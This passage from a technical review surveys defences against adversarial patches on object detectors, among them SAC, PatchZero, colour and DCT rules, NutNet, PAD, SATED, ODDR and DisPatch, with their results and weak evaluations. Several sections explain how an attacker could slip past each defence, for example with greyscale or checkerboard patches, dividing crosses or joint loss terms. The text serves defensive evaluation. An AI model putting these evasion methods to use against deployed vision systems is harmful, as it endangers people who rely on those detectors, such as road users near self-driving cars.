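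This applies to an attacker who has the weights of both the segmenter and the detector. Without them, the attacker would need a patch that transfers to two networks. The patches were also digital, because COCO and VOC are collections of existing photographs. A printed patch has to fool the detector and keep its oracle scores low from many distances and angles, and under different lighting, which is a harder optimisation problem. That problem may well be solvable, but the figures for digital patches don't measure how often a printed patch would work.

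SAC and PatchZero could share a weakness that a different kind of oracle lacks, so their failures don't prove that every oracle must fail. Both use neural networks trained on examples of patches, and both networks produce a smooth score that an attacker can lower. Rules about colour and texture don't depend on such examples, although greyscale patches got around some of the rules in the 2022 paper. The adaptive attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues cover a wider range of defences and give a better idea of how common such failures are.

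A proof that every patch below the threshold is harmless would establish the premise for a future oracle, but detectors are so complex that such a proof seems a long way off. Without one, a defender can only report which attacks failed and how hard the attackers tried.

### Whether OOD detectors have a general weakness

OOD detectors for image classification face a related problem. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 post-hoc detectors, which add an OOD score to an already trained classifier. They calculate the score from the classifier's internal features, its logits (raw outputs) or its class probabilities.

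The researchers rate two of the 16 methods as partly robust to adversarial examples and none as fully robust. Most were probably not designed to resist them. The study lists the datasets originally used to test the methods, and only one entry includes adversarial examples. The others consist of natural images, such as textures or unfamiliar species.

Such a detector might miss an attack because its score comes from the network that the attacker is manipulating. Suppose an attacker adds a little computed noise to an image of a dog, and the classifier becomes 99 per cent confident that it shows a cat. A detector that flags low confidence will accept the image, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. The content isn't unfamiliar either, because the image still shows a dog.

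That explanation doesn't carry over directly to SAC or PatchZero, whose segmenters are separate networks trained to recognise patches. The study also deals with classifiers and gives each image a single score. More importantly, its attacks targeted only the classifier. In the equivalent test, SAC and PatchZero both did well against patches computed to fool the detector alone. The 16 methods therefore failed an easier test than the one that defeated the segmenters, and would presumably do no better against an attacker who also targeted their scores.

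Lorenz and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of attack and propose testing OOD detectors in stages, starting with adversarial examples on a common dataset and ending with adaptive attacks. They don't consider robustness to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors in general. This is reasonable for a detector that mainly has to recognise unfamiliar animals, but it would leave out the most important test for a patch defence, whose only purpose is to stop attackers.

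In earlier research that more closely parallels the joint attack, an attacker slightly alters an out-of-distribution (OOD) image so that the OOD detector accepts it as normal. Many OOD detectors are easy to evade this way, including some whose adversarial training works against attacks on ordinary images. A patch attacker similarly adjusts an unusual pattern until the oracle accepts it, but the pattern must still fool the object detector. The patch attacker also has more freedom, because they can change each pixel by any amount.

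Stoica (2026) tested ROSS, an OOD detector for image classification that smooths its scores with random noise. An adaptive attack that averaged gradients over several noisy copies did less damage than a standard attack that ignored the smoothing, and ROSS's false-positive rate was about 7 per cent lower under the adaptive attack. Stoica attributes this to the small amount of noise, which leaves the standard gradients precise, whereas averaging over random copies makes them less reliable. Stoica denies that the smoothing masks gradients.

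The explanation is plausible, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can always use the standard attack instead. The best adaptive attack therefore can't be weaker than the standard one, so this experiment mainly shows that the adaptive attack it tested was a poor one.

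## Rules about colour and texture

A defender can write rules by hand for how patches differ from photographs, instead of training a network to recognise patches. Feng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with three rules, one about fine detail and two about colour. They returned to the idea in December 2024 with SemPrior, a set of colour oracles that can work alone or alongside a trained segmenter.

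### Fine detail on a flat surface

Liu and colleagues describe local gradient smoothing, one of the defences tested against SAC, as relying on the observation that patches add concentrated high-frequency noise, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Leaves and railings also contain a lot of fine detail, so Feng and colleagues look for fine detail in places where a depth map, an image that records distance instead of colour, shows no edges. A tree has many depth edges because its leaves are at different distances, while a printed sheet has none inside its border.

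Their rule measures fine detail with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT describes an 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. With g(i, j) as the brightness in column i and row j, both counted from 0 to 7, the strength of each pattern is

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ g(i, j) · cos((2i + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2j + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum covers all 64 pixels, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. A larger u or v means faster changes across or down the block. The rule adds up the absolute values of F for the 16 patterns in which u and v are both at least 4.

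A plain grey block scores zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores about 1,530. A checkerboard of two greys 50 levels apart scores about 300, which is the limit Feng and colleagues chose.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the edges in the depth map.
2. Slide an 8 × 8 window across the image and compute the DCT score at each position.
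3. Set the score to zero wherever the window contains a depth edge, then apply a 17-pixel median filter, which removes isolated peaks.
4. Rescale the scores and keep the positions above 64/255. If they form no connected region of at least 500 pixels, try 32/255 and then 16/255.
5. Take the largest region and draw a rectangle around it. Black out the rectangle if the region covers at least 3,000 pixels and fills at least 70 per cent of the rectangle, and if the original scores inside average at least 300.

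These settings miss several kinds of patch. A region of 3,000 pixels is equivalent to a square of about 55 × 55, so smaller patches get through. The rule examines only the largest region, so it can remove at most one of two separate patches. A diamond would also escape because it fills only half of an upright rectangle, although Feng and colleagues say the shape assumption can be changed.

Coarser patterns are harder to detect with this rule. If the black and white squares are four pixels wide instead of one, the average score falls to around 260, just below the limit. Many attackers already avoid fine detail in patches meant for printing, for example by adding Thys and colleagues' total variation term, as *AntiStyler* describes. An attacker might also add depth edges, perhaps by gluing raised strips to the patch, because the rule ignores detail next to such edges.

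### Many vivid hues close together

Colour patches often pack many bright colours into a small area. To find them, the second rule converts the image to HSV, which describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (vividness) and value (brightness). The rule divides the colour wheel into 16 bins and slides a 9 × 9 window over the image. If the hues in the window fall into at least 11 bins and the average saturation is at least 64, the rule sets the central pixel to black.

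Saturation matters because hue means little in grey parts of an image. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 128, 127 and 127 counts as red, while one with 127, 128 and 127 counts as green, although both look grey. Tiny colour variations on a concrete wall can therefore produce many hues. Without the saturation requirement, the rule would have changed an average of 1,320 natural pixels per training image instead of 33.

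Few natural scenes meet both conditions. A stop sign is vivid but has only one or two hues. A rainbow-coloured umbrella has many hues, but up close each stripe is wider than the window. From far enough away, several of its stripes might fit into nine pixels, and the rule might remove part of its surface.

An attacker needs to avoid only one of the conditions. A greyscale patch has zero saturation everywhere, so it passes however complex its pattern is. A patch with ten vivid hues also passes.

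### Colours that rarely occur

The third rule applies to single pixels. It divides the range of possible colours into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 bins and counts how many pixels in the training images fall into each. A colour is anomalous if its bin contains at most one pixel per image on average. This leaves 1,362 valid bins, about a third of the total. The rule replaces every anomalous colour with the nearest valid one.

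Of the three, this rule comes closest to the ideal preprocessor, which would move each input to the nearest natural image. The other two paint regions black, which doesn't make them natural. But because this rule changes each pixel separately, it can leave a patch's pattern intact. For example, it might turn a bright magenta shape on a bright green background into a duller purple shape on a duller green background, and the detector could still respond to the outline.

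Feng and colleagues also tried a rule about object size. An object's real height is roughly its height in pixels times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels, so a false "car" on a nearby patch might come out as 30 centimetres tall. The rule raised mAP and reduced false detections, but it lowered the share of labelled objects that the detector found. The researchers blamed noisy labels, since many small boxes in the dataset don't correspond to objects, and left the rule out of their main tests.

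### The CARLA experiment

The team tested the three rules on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The dataset came from Armory, a toolkit for testing defences, and had 4,727 training images and 165 test images, each with a depth map. Armory also provided the weights for the detector, a Faster R-CNN. The team applied the rules in the order described above, and the detector needed no retraining.

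All the attacks were versions of Robust DPatch:

- The ordinary attack ignored the defence.
- The greyscale attack removed all colour from the patch, which gets it past the HSV rule. It also put a white cross eight pixels wide through the middle, which divides the patch into quarters and makes it harder for the DCT rule to find one large rectangle.
- The clamping attack allowed some colour. After each step, it limited saturation to 64 and moved anomalous colours to the nearest valid ones. Its patch had a cross too, but the attack could choose the cross's colour.

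Feng and colleagues credit an outside evaluation team with the greyscale attack. In the table, a false box is one with confidence above 0.5 that matches no real object. The last column gives the share of labelled objects found above the same confidence.

| Defence | Attack | mAP | False boxes per image | Objects found, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.67 | 0.81 | 52.74 |
| None | Ordinary | 19.33 | 7.2 | 51.64 |
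| Three rules | None | 44.67 | 0.79 | 52.06 |
| Three rules | Ordinary | 44.33 | 0.89 | 53.39 |
| Three rules | Greyscale | 38.00 | 3.3 | 52.74 |
| Three rules | Clamping | 43.33 | 1.3 | 52.71 |

The rules almost completely stopped the ordinary attack. The greyscale attack did the most damage, but the defended detector's mAP was still nearly twice the undefended detector's under the ordinary attack.

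However, the experiment shows very little about hiding attacks, because the ordinary attack hid almost no pedestrians for the defence to recover. The attack cut the undefended detector's mAP by more than half, but the detector still found almost as many real objects as before. The damage came from more than six extra false boxes per image, which must often have outranked correct ones.

Under the greyscale attack, mAP recovered about three quarters of its loss, but there were still 3.3 false boxes per image, about four times as many as on clean images. That would be a serious problem for a car that brakes for false detections.

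### How strong the attacks were

Robust DPatch is a fairly weak attack in this setting. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* compares it with a second attack, listed as Adversarial Patch, on an undefended detector and 20 street-level test images. Robust DPatch lowered mAP from 79 to 72, while Adversarial Patch lowered it to 38 and produced 42.6 false boxes per image instead of 4.8. Adversarial Patch also reduced the share of objects found from 82 to 57 per cent, so a patch can hide objects in these scenes. The mAP without an attack is much higher than in the 2022 experiment, so the setups differ and only the ranking of the attacks carries over.

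The ranking was the same on 20 development images from CARLA's overhead set, where mAP fell from 65 to 43 under Robust DPatch and to 5 under Adversarial Patch. For the Dynamic APRICOT dataset, Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives success rates against an undefended detector of 56 per cent for Robust DPatch and 99 per cent for masked PGD, a standard gradient attack confined to the patch area.

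Feng and colleagues also ran their attacks for only 100 steps of size 0.05. Armory used 2,000 steps of size 0.002, so its attack could adjust colours 25 times more finely. Lee and Kolter, who developed the method, used 300,000 steps.

The researchers then removed rules to see how much each contributed, and adjusted the attacks to match the rules that remained. For instance, when no colour rule was active, the greyscale attack kept its colours and used only the white cross. The table gives mAP.

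| Rules in use | Ordinary attack | Greyscale attack | Clamping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 33.67 | 31.33 | 18.33 |
| DCT and HSV | 44.33 | 36.67 | 44.67 |
| DCT, HSV and rare colours | 44.33 | 38.00 | 43.33 |

The DCT rule alone gave no protection against the clamping attack, and mAP was 18.33, slightly below the undefended detector's 19.33. With no colour rule to satisfy, an attacker could use any colours and defeat the DCT rule just by dividing the patch with a cross.

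The clamping attack did no damage against the DCT and HSV rules together, while the greyscale attack lowered mAP to 36.67. But every greyscale patch satisfies the clamping attack's saturation limit, and the clamping attack could also have chosen a white cross, so its most harmful possible patch is at least as harmful as the most harmful greyscale patch. The optimiser must have failed to find such a patch, so this result isn't evidence that the rules stopped coloured patches.

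A stronger greyscale attack also seems likely. When only the DCT rule was active, neither adaptive attack had to limit its colours, and they differed mainly in the cross. The attack with a white cross left mAP at 31.33, while the one with an adjustable cross lowered it to 18.33. The greyscale attack on the full defence used a white cross. Letting it choose the cross's shade of grey would have been a simple improvement, but the 2022 experiments don't include it.

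Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist. They suggest running more steps and smoothing small, carefully chosen parts of the patch, rather than clearing a whole cross or limiting saturation everywhere. They also suggest adding the rules to the attack's loss instead of correcting the patch after each step. The joint attack that later defeated SAC and PatchZero used a similar idea, with the segmenter in place of the rules. The 38.00 is therefore an upper bound on the defended detector's mAP under the best possible attack.

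### What the rules changed in natural images

A useful rule should change many patch pixels and few natural ones. The table gives the average number of pixels changed per image. The last column covers only pixels inside patches.

| Rules in use | Natural pixels, training images | Natural pixels, test images | Patch pixels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 431 | 46 | 6,678 |
| HSV | 33 | 8 | 5,874 |
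| Rare colours | 286 | 4,798 | 2,813 |
| All three | 748 | 4,853 | 7,579 |

The HSV rule did best, changing about 700 patch pixels for every natural pixel in the test images. The rare-colour rule changed more natural pixels than patch pixels, and about 17 times as many natural pixels per test image as per training image. Its measure of rarity came from the training images, and the test images evidently contained many colours that those images lacked. Both sets came from the same simulator, so the rule might do considerably worse when moved to a different city or camera.

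None of this lowered clean mAP, which stayed at 44.67. The colour rule affected only about 1 per cent of each test image, and it replaced colours with nearby ones instead of black. Rounding might also have hidden very small losses. All the reported mAP values are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that they are averages of three class scores, each rounded to a whole percentage.

An average can also hide severe damage to a few images. The DCT rule blacks out at least 3,000 pixels whenever it acts. An average of 46 natural pixels over 165 test images comes to about 7,700 pixels, so the damage probably comes from one or two images that each lost a large rectangle. If the rectangle covered a pedestrian, the detector would miss that pedestrian, but the average over the test set would hardly change.

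Jing, Wang and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation more broadly in *False Positives Matter*. They argue that defences which remove patches improve the main performance scores but overlook false positives, meaning natural regions that the defence mistakes for patches. Removing these regions can make an image much less usable, for example because a person reviewing the footage may need details that the detector doesn't.

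These rules may also produce more mistakes on real streets than on simulated ones. A poster or a mural can be flat, detailed and colourful, which makes it similar to a patch by every measure the rules use. The CARLA images can't show how often this would happen in a real city.

### SemPrior

SemPrior, the defence in the December 2024 version of the paper, uses several oracles that check for anomalous colour patterns. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues base these oracles on semantic priors, their term for explicit rules about what natural images look like, such as which colours occur together. They found that trained patch segmenters do not easily learn such rules unaided, and that adding them improved the defence.

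A possible explanation for this finding is that training rewards a segmenter only for labelling its examples correctly. A neural network could easily learn to count hues, but if strong texture already identifies nearly every training patch, it gains little by also learning which colours rarely appear together. Simple cues were enough for the patch finder that Braunegg and colleagues trained on random noise. An attacker who removes those cues may then defeat the segmenter with a patch whose colours a hand-written rule would still flag.

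Explicit rules may also be harder to evade with small changes. An attacker can often lower a network's score by adjusting many pixels slightly while hardly altering the pattern, but reducing the number of hues in a window from 12 to 10 requires removing two hues. However, an attacker who knows the rule knows exactly what to change.

SemPrior reportedly raised adversarial mAP by up to 40 per cent on its own, and by up to 60 per cent over SAC alone when the two were combined. These are the best results across the tests, and the typical gain could be much smaller.

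It is also unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. SAC's mAP on COCO was 6.2 under the joint attack. A relative gain of 60 per cent would raise it to only 9.9, still a near-total failure. A gain of 60 points would raise it to 66.2, which is impossible in practice because SAC's starting score in that test was 53.6. The largest gain must therefore be either relative or from a different test. Without the scores before and after, readers can't tell from the 60 per cent figure whether the combined defence is good enough to use.

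The paper has apparently not been peer reviewed, and Feng's university page still listed it as a preprint in July 2026. The results may still be right, but only the team that designed SemPrior seems to have tested it. Their earlier experiment shows why outside testing matters, since the outside team's greyscale attack did more damage to the full defence than the clamping attack did.

### When combining oracles helps

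Suppose P₁ is the set of patches that get past one oracle and P₂ the set that get past another. If a defence removes whatever either oracle flags, a patch has to be in both sets to survive whole. With d(p) for the damage that patch p does to the detector's output,

max of d(p) over P₁ ∩ P₂ ≤ max of d(p) over P₁

Adding a second oracle leaves the attacker fewer patches to choose from, so the most harmful patch that gets past the defence can't do more harm than before. But if the most harmful patch that gets past the first oracle also gets past the second, the worst case is unchanged, and the second oracle adds only false positives and a new way for attackers to make the defence erase real objects.

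In the 2022 results, adding the HSV rule to the DCT rule raised the lowest mAP across the three attacks from 18.33 to 36.67. Many of the patches that got past the DCT rule evidently relied on vivid colours, so the HSV rule excluded some of the most harmful ones. The same results suggest that the rare-colour rule was hardly worth including. Adding it raised the lowest mAP by only 1.33 points, to 38.00, and false boxes under the greyscale attack rose from 3.0 to 3.3 per image. It also caused about 99 per cent of the changes to natural pixels in the test images.

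It also isn't clear whether the DCT rule was worth including, because Feng and colleagues report mAP under attack for the combined rules but not for the HSV rule without the DCT rule.

Combining the rules can look more effective than it is. On natural test images, the pixel changes from the three separate rules add up almost exactly to the total for all three together, because the rules made their mistakes in different places. On patches, the separate counts add up to about 15,400 pixels, but the combined defence changed only 7,579, because the rules mostly flagged the same pixels. Against an attacker who ignores the defence, the first rule therefore provides most of the benefit, while each added rule brings more false positives. The extra rules help mainly if the attacker tries to evade the first one.

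*PAD* (2024) shows a similarly mixed result for a defence with two cues: how unrelated a region's content is to its surroundings, and how much its image properties differ from the rest of the picture. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded 2.27 per cent of the time against both cues, 3.03 per cent against unrelated content alone and 4.54 per cent against image properties alone. Using both cues also worked best on YOLOv2. On YOLOv3, no attack succeeded against unrelated content alone, but 0.60 per cent succeeded against both cues. Unrelated content alone also did slightly better than both cues on YOLOv8n. Most of the differences are a fraction of a percentage point, so they may not mean much. The people who made these patches also knew nothing about the defence, so the test can't show whether two cues are harder to evade than one.

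A segmenter and a set of colour rules are a more promising pair, because they may fail on different patches. If a patch gets past SAC by using unusual colours, SemPrior can still catch it. An attacker who knows about both would extend the joint attack with another term:

maximise over p: E[ J( h(x'), y ) − w₁ · O₁(x') − w₂ · O₂(x') ]

Here O₁ is the segmenter's average score on the patch, O₂ measures how far the patch breaks the colour rules, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each matters. This attack is harder to run well because the attacker has to choose two weights, and because a count of hues usually has a gradient of zero, since a tiny change in colour rarely moves a pixel into another bin. The attacker would need to use a smooth approximation to the count or restrict the patch to a few permitted colours from the start. If the attacker skips this work and the attack fails, the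 combined defence will look stronger than it is.

A fair comparison would also hold the number of false positives constant. Adding SemPrior to SAC makes the defence remove more of the image, but so does lowering SAC's threshold. The colour rules are worth adding only if, for the same number of natural pixels changed, they stop more harmful patches than the lower threshold does.

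## Defences that need no examples of patches

A patch segmenter depends on the examples in its training data, and a hand-written rule covers only the property its designer thought of. Several newer defences avoid both limits by learning from clean photographs what natural images look like, or by searching for content that doesn't fit the rest of the image.

The table divides each defence into an OOD oracle and an OOD smoother. This is an interpretation, because the defences' designers don't divide them this way. It fits NutNet and DisPatch most closely, because both papers describe patches as out-of-distribution content.

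| Defence | OOD oracle | OOD smoother |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A network's error in reconstructing each small block | Paints flagged pixels grey |
| PAD | How unrelated a region is to its surroundings, and how its image quality differs | Paints the region black |
| SATED | A language model's judgement of what doesn't belong in the scene | Generates new content from a written instruction |
| ODDR | How easily a fragment separates from the others in the same image | Simplifies the region mathematically |
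| DisPatch | The difference between the image and a regenerated copy | Copies in the regenerated content |

Each team tested its own defence, so most of the scores come from people with an interest in the result.

### NutNet: reconstructing small blocks

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the defence NutNet around a very small autoencoder. This network should reconstruct a piece of road well but a patch badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an OOD score.

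Training on clean images alone isn't enough, because the network learns to copy whatever it receives, patches included. Lin and colleagues therefore paste blocks of random noise into the training images and teach the network to turn those images into noise. With g as the autoencoder, x a clean image, t the noise and H the operation that pastes it in, the objective is

minimise over g: d( x, g(x) ) + |μ( g(H(x, t)) )| + d( σ²( g(H(x, t)) ), 1 )

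where d measures a difference, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the output. The first term rewards accurate copies of clean images. The other two push the output for altered images towards a mean of zero and a variance of one. (The printed formula lacks the bars around μ, but without them the network could lower the loss indefinitely by making the mean more negative.)

At run time, NutNet works in five steps:

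1. Cut a 416 × 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels.
2. Reconstruct each block.
3. Flag the blocks whose average error is above a threshold.
4. Within those blocks, flag the pixels whose own error is above a second threshold.
5. Paint the flagged pixels grey.

Because the blocks are small, a patch that covers a tiny part of the image can still fill a whole block, so natural pixels don't dilute its error. Small blocks also allow a small network. NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's segmenter, and adds about 8 per cent to the detector's running time.

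On INRIA, a dataset of photographs of people, the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 96.1 to 20.6. NutNet raised it to 83.7, but lowered average precision on clean images by one point. It did even better against hallucination attacks. For a patch that YOLOv3 mistook for a person, NutNet reduced the average precision of the false "person" detections from 95.2 to 0.2 (lower is better). Against a naturalistic patch on YOLOv4, however, NutNet lowered average precision from 87.7 to 85.1.

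Choosing the two thresholds involves a compromise between removing hallucinated objects and detecting real ones. With the strictest pair that Lin and colleagues tried on YOLOv2, the hallucinated person disappeared completely, but average precision was 80.0 on clean images and 64.8 under a hiding attack. The loosest pair raised those scores to 87.7 and 79.4, but the hallucinated person still had an average precision of 45.7.

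NutNet trains without adversarial patches, but it uses noise blocks as a crude substitute. Braunegg and colleagues had already found that a network trained on random noise could recognise most printed patches. NutNet may partly depend on the same resemblance between noise and patches, although Lin and colleagues got similar results with a different kind of noise.

### PAD: unrelated content and uneven image quality

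*PAD* requires no training on patches. It looks for two properties that its designers expect any patch to have, regardless of appearance.

The first is unrelated content, which the paper calls semantic independence. PAD estimates it from the mutual information between neighbouring windows A and B:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, a measure of how unpredictable its pixels are, and H(A | B) is the unpredictability that remains once B is known. Suppose half the pixels in each window are black and half are white. The mutual information is 1 bit if every pixel in A matches the one in the same position in B, because knowing B then removes all uncertainty about A, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

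One weakness of this measure is that a blank wall also has zero mutual information with its neighbours, because its pixels are perfectly predictable even without them. The published formulas also seem to contradict the description. They use mutual information as the score and keep the highest values, which would favour regions closely related to their surroundings. Either the formulas omit a step that reverses the score, or the score measures something else, such as texture.

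The second property is spatial heterogeneity, or uneven image quality. JPEG compression changes a region least when the quality setting is close to the one used when that region was last saved. PAD recompresses the whole image at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes. A patch from another source tends to change by a different amount than the scene around it.

PAD then averages the two maps and keeps the highest fifth of the values. After removing isolated specks, it compares the result with outlines from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. If more than half of an outlined region lies inside the map, PAD paints that region black. Because PAD keeps a fixed share of the values, it marks suspicious areas in every clean image too, and the later steps have to remove them. They evidently do this well enough for detection, since clean mAP on INRIA fell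 by at most half a point with each of three detectors.

PAD's results under attack varied widely. On YOLOv5s, it raised mAP from 37.8 to 93.0 against a noisy DPatch, but only from 36.0 to 42.0 against one naturalistic patch. It was still the best of the five defences in that test.

Digital tests may also overstate how well PAD works. Pasting a patch into an image file creates a difference in image quality between the patch and its surroundings, whether or not the patch is adversarial. When a camera records a printed patch and its surroundings together, much of this difference disappears. *PAD* states that image quality is the better cue in digital tests and unrelated content the better one in physical tests.

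### SATED: asking whether something belongs

PAD, NutNet and similar defences sometimes remove faces and shop windows. Jing and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to a lack of semantic understanding. A face may be detailed and differ from the coat below it, but a human viewer can see that it belongs on a person.

Their defence, SATED, uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, to make this judgement. The model needs no further training on patches, although its instructions describe them: a patch covers a limited area, aims to mislead a vision system, and differs in meaning and style from the scene. The procedure is:

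1. The model scans the image for candidates that fit the description.
2. It considers whether each candidate is related to its surroundings, and reconsiders those that are.
3. It returns a box and a point for each remaining patch, an explanation, and a written instruction for the repair.
4. A newer version of Segment Anything turns the boxes and points into an exact mask.
5. An image generator, FLUX.1-fill, replaces the masked area according to the instruction.

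Jing and colleagues measured how accurately several defences located a flower-shaped patch on the INRIA photographs. The second column gives the share of flagged pixels that weren't part of a patch. An image counts as having a noticeable false positive if its falsely flagged pixels exceed 10% of its correctly flagged ones. A patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. All figures are percentages.

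| Defence | Falsely flagged pixels | Images with noticeable false positives | Patches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| PAD | 61.5 | 87.5 | 55.2 |
| NutNet | 63.6 | 99.7 | 85.4 |
| SATED | 1.4 | 1.0 | 84.8 |

NutNet and SATED found almost the same share of patches, but nearly two thirds of the pixels that NutNet removed were natural. SAC made few mistakes, mainly because it detected almost nothing.

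The second step, in which the model reconsiders related content, reduced noticeable false positives only slightly. Across four kinds of patch, the highest rate was 5.2 per cent of images without this step and 4.9 per cent with it. Most of the improvement over earlier defences therefore seems to come from the model's general ability to interpret images.

The detection scores are high as well. The table gives mAP on INRIA, with the attacked scores averaged over 11 patches.

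| Detector | Clean, no defence | Clean, SATED | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, PAD | Attacked, SATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 97.1 | 97.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 | 92.3 |
| YOLOv8n | 96.4 | 96.9 | 67.1 | 84.1 | 92.9 |
| DETR | 94.8 | 94.5 | 80.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 |

A defence's score can depend heavily on who runs the experiment. In the same tests, Faster R-CNN had a lower mAP with NutNet than with no defence on all six patches that *PAD* lists as natural-looking. In Lin and colleagues' own test of a naturalistic patch on Faster R-CNN, NutNet raised average precision from 78.2 to 87.7, but it had almost no effect once they blurred, rotated and shifted the patch.

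Jing and colleagues do not report a running time for SATED. It runs three large models on each image, so it is probably too slow for a moving car.

### ODDR: simplifying the patch

*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023; published at ICCV in 2025) looks for outliers within a single image. It cuts the image into overlapping fragments of 20 × 20 pixels, taken every 10 pixels, and analyses them with an isolation forest.

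An isolation forest consists of many random trees, 500 in this case. Each tree splits the fragments again and again, by choosing one pixel value and a random threshold each time, until each fragment is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual fragments tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The anomaly score is

s = 2^( −h / c(n) )

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the fragment and c(n) is the number expected for n fragments. A 416 × 416 image gives about 1,600 fragments, and each tree uses a random 30 per cent of them, or 480, for which c is about 11.5. A fragment that needs 11.5 splits scores 0.50, while one that needs only five scores 0.74.

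ODDR treats the highest-scoring 15 to 20 per cent of fragments as outliers (240 to 320 in this example). Like PAD, it therefore finds candidates in every clean image. It places a mask only where enough candidates form a cluster, and centres this square mask on the cluster's highest-scoring fragment.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first tried filling this square with its mean colour. That worked when the mask matched the patch closely, but a larger mask also erased real content. They prefer singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix of pixel values as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. ODDR keeps only the strongest patterns, amounting to 70 to 85 per cent of the information. Natural content under the mask loses detail but doesn't disappear, and the method takes much less computation than running a generator.

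The defence is weak against patches that are simple in this mathematical sense but still have strong contrast. A black-and-white checkerboard is the sum of just two equally strong patterns, a uniform grey and an alternating pattern. To keep more than half of the information, the defence has to keep both, so it leaves the checkerboard unchanged if the mask fits it exactly. Fine random noise would lose much more. An attacker could therefore look for an effective patch made of stripes or checks, although rotating it in the scene would make it less simple.

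Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the patch by Thys and colleagues on a YOLO detector and report an average precision of 83.2 on INRIA and 93.5 on CASIA, a set of indoor scenes. In their tests on classifiers, an adversarial patch lowered one network's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.2 to 39.3 per cent, and ODDR raised it to 79.1 per cent.

### DisPatch: regenerating the image first

The other defences find a patch and then decide what to put in its place. *DisPatch* reverses the order and uses the replacement to find the patch. Its diffusion model was trained on COCO and needs no further training:

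1. Resize the image to 512 × 512 pixels and divide it into a checkerboard of 16-pixel squares.
2. Remove every second square and let the model fill the gaps from the squares that remain.
3. Do the same with the other half of the squares, then combine the generated squares into a complete new image.
4. Measure how far each pixel's colour has moved from the original, and blur the result to reduce noise.
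5. Divide the pixels into two groups, with small and large changes, using the clustering method k-means.
6. Replace the pixels in the second group with their regenerated versions.

The last three steps limit the damage that regeneration does to real objects. Under the attack by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 85.3 when the whole regenerated image was used and 90.3 when DisPatch replaced only the suspicious pixels.

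The patched area can still look like a patch after DisPatch has processed the image, because half of the patch is visible during each pass and the model uses it as context for filling in the other half. The researchers noticed such patterns in their output but report that the patterns no longer fooled the detector.

The main test used INRIA with YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The table gives mAP averaged over the three detectors.

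| Attack | No defence | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 55.5 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 92.2 |
| Naturalistic patch | 76.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| AdvTexture, as a patch | 73.9 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

DisPatch performed better overall, but PAD did slightly better on AdvTexture and had higher average recall under attack (68.1 compared with 66.7). PAD took more than a minute per image, while DisPatch took 0.32 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. At about three images a second, DisPatch is too slow for driving but fast enough for reviewing recorded footage.

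### Half a stop sign

Suppose a patch covers the right half of an 80 × 80 pixel stop sign, leaving the letters S and T visible, and the oracle marks exactly the patch. The smoother then has to fill 40 × 80 pixels whose original content is missing from the image.

| Replacement | What it can restore | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | The detector mistakes the rectangle for an object |
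| Mean colour | Nothing | Half a sign may be too little to recognise |
| Inpainting from the edges | Some of the red surface and outline | The shape blurs and the letters stay missing |
| Dimension reduction | Nothing behind the patch | Parts of the patch survive |
| Image generator | A complete sign, including the letters | The sign disappears, or a false object appears |

A plain fill can still be enough, because detectors often recognise partly hidden objects. But the detector also has to infer how far the sign extends. A box around the visible half has an IoU of exactly 0.50 with the true box. A box one pixel narrower would have an IoU of 0.49, and the sign would count as missed.

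Inpainting from the edges continues nearby colours and lines into the gap. It may extend the red surface some way to the right and continue the top and bottom edges of the octagon. It uses no information about what stop signs look like, so it can't fill in the letters O and P.

An image generator can fill in the missing part of a stop sign because its training images included many stop signs. The result is a guess, and more than one guess may look natural. If trees surround the sign, the generator might continue the trees across the gap and leave a red fragment that the detector does not recognise as a sign. If the patch covered the whole sign, an empty post would also look natural.

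The same process can add an object that isn't in the scene. Given the left half of a round red advertisement, a generator might complete it as a stop sign. An attacker could try to cause this by placing a harmless red shape beside a patch that is easy to detect. The oracle would correctly remove the patch, and the smoother would then create the false sign.

Even an ideal preprocessor that always returned a natural image could make these mistakes, because a street with a stop sign and the same street without one are both natural. DisPatch would probably not complete the sign, because it fills each gap using the remaining squares of the patch. SATED removes the whole patch before generating new content, so it can more easily restore the sign, but it can also more easily fill the area with the wrong content.

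### Comparing the replacements in tests

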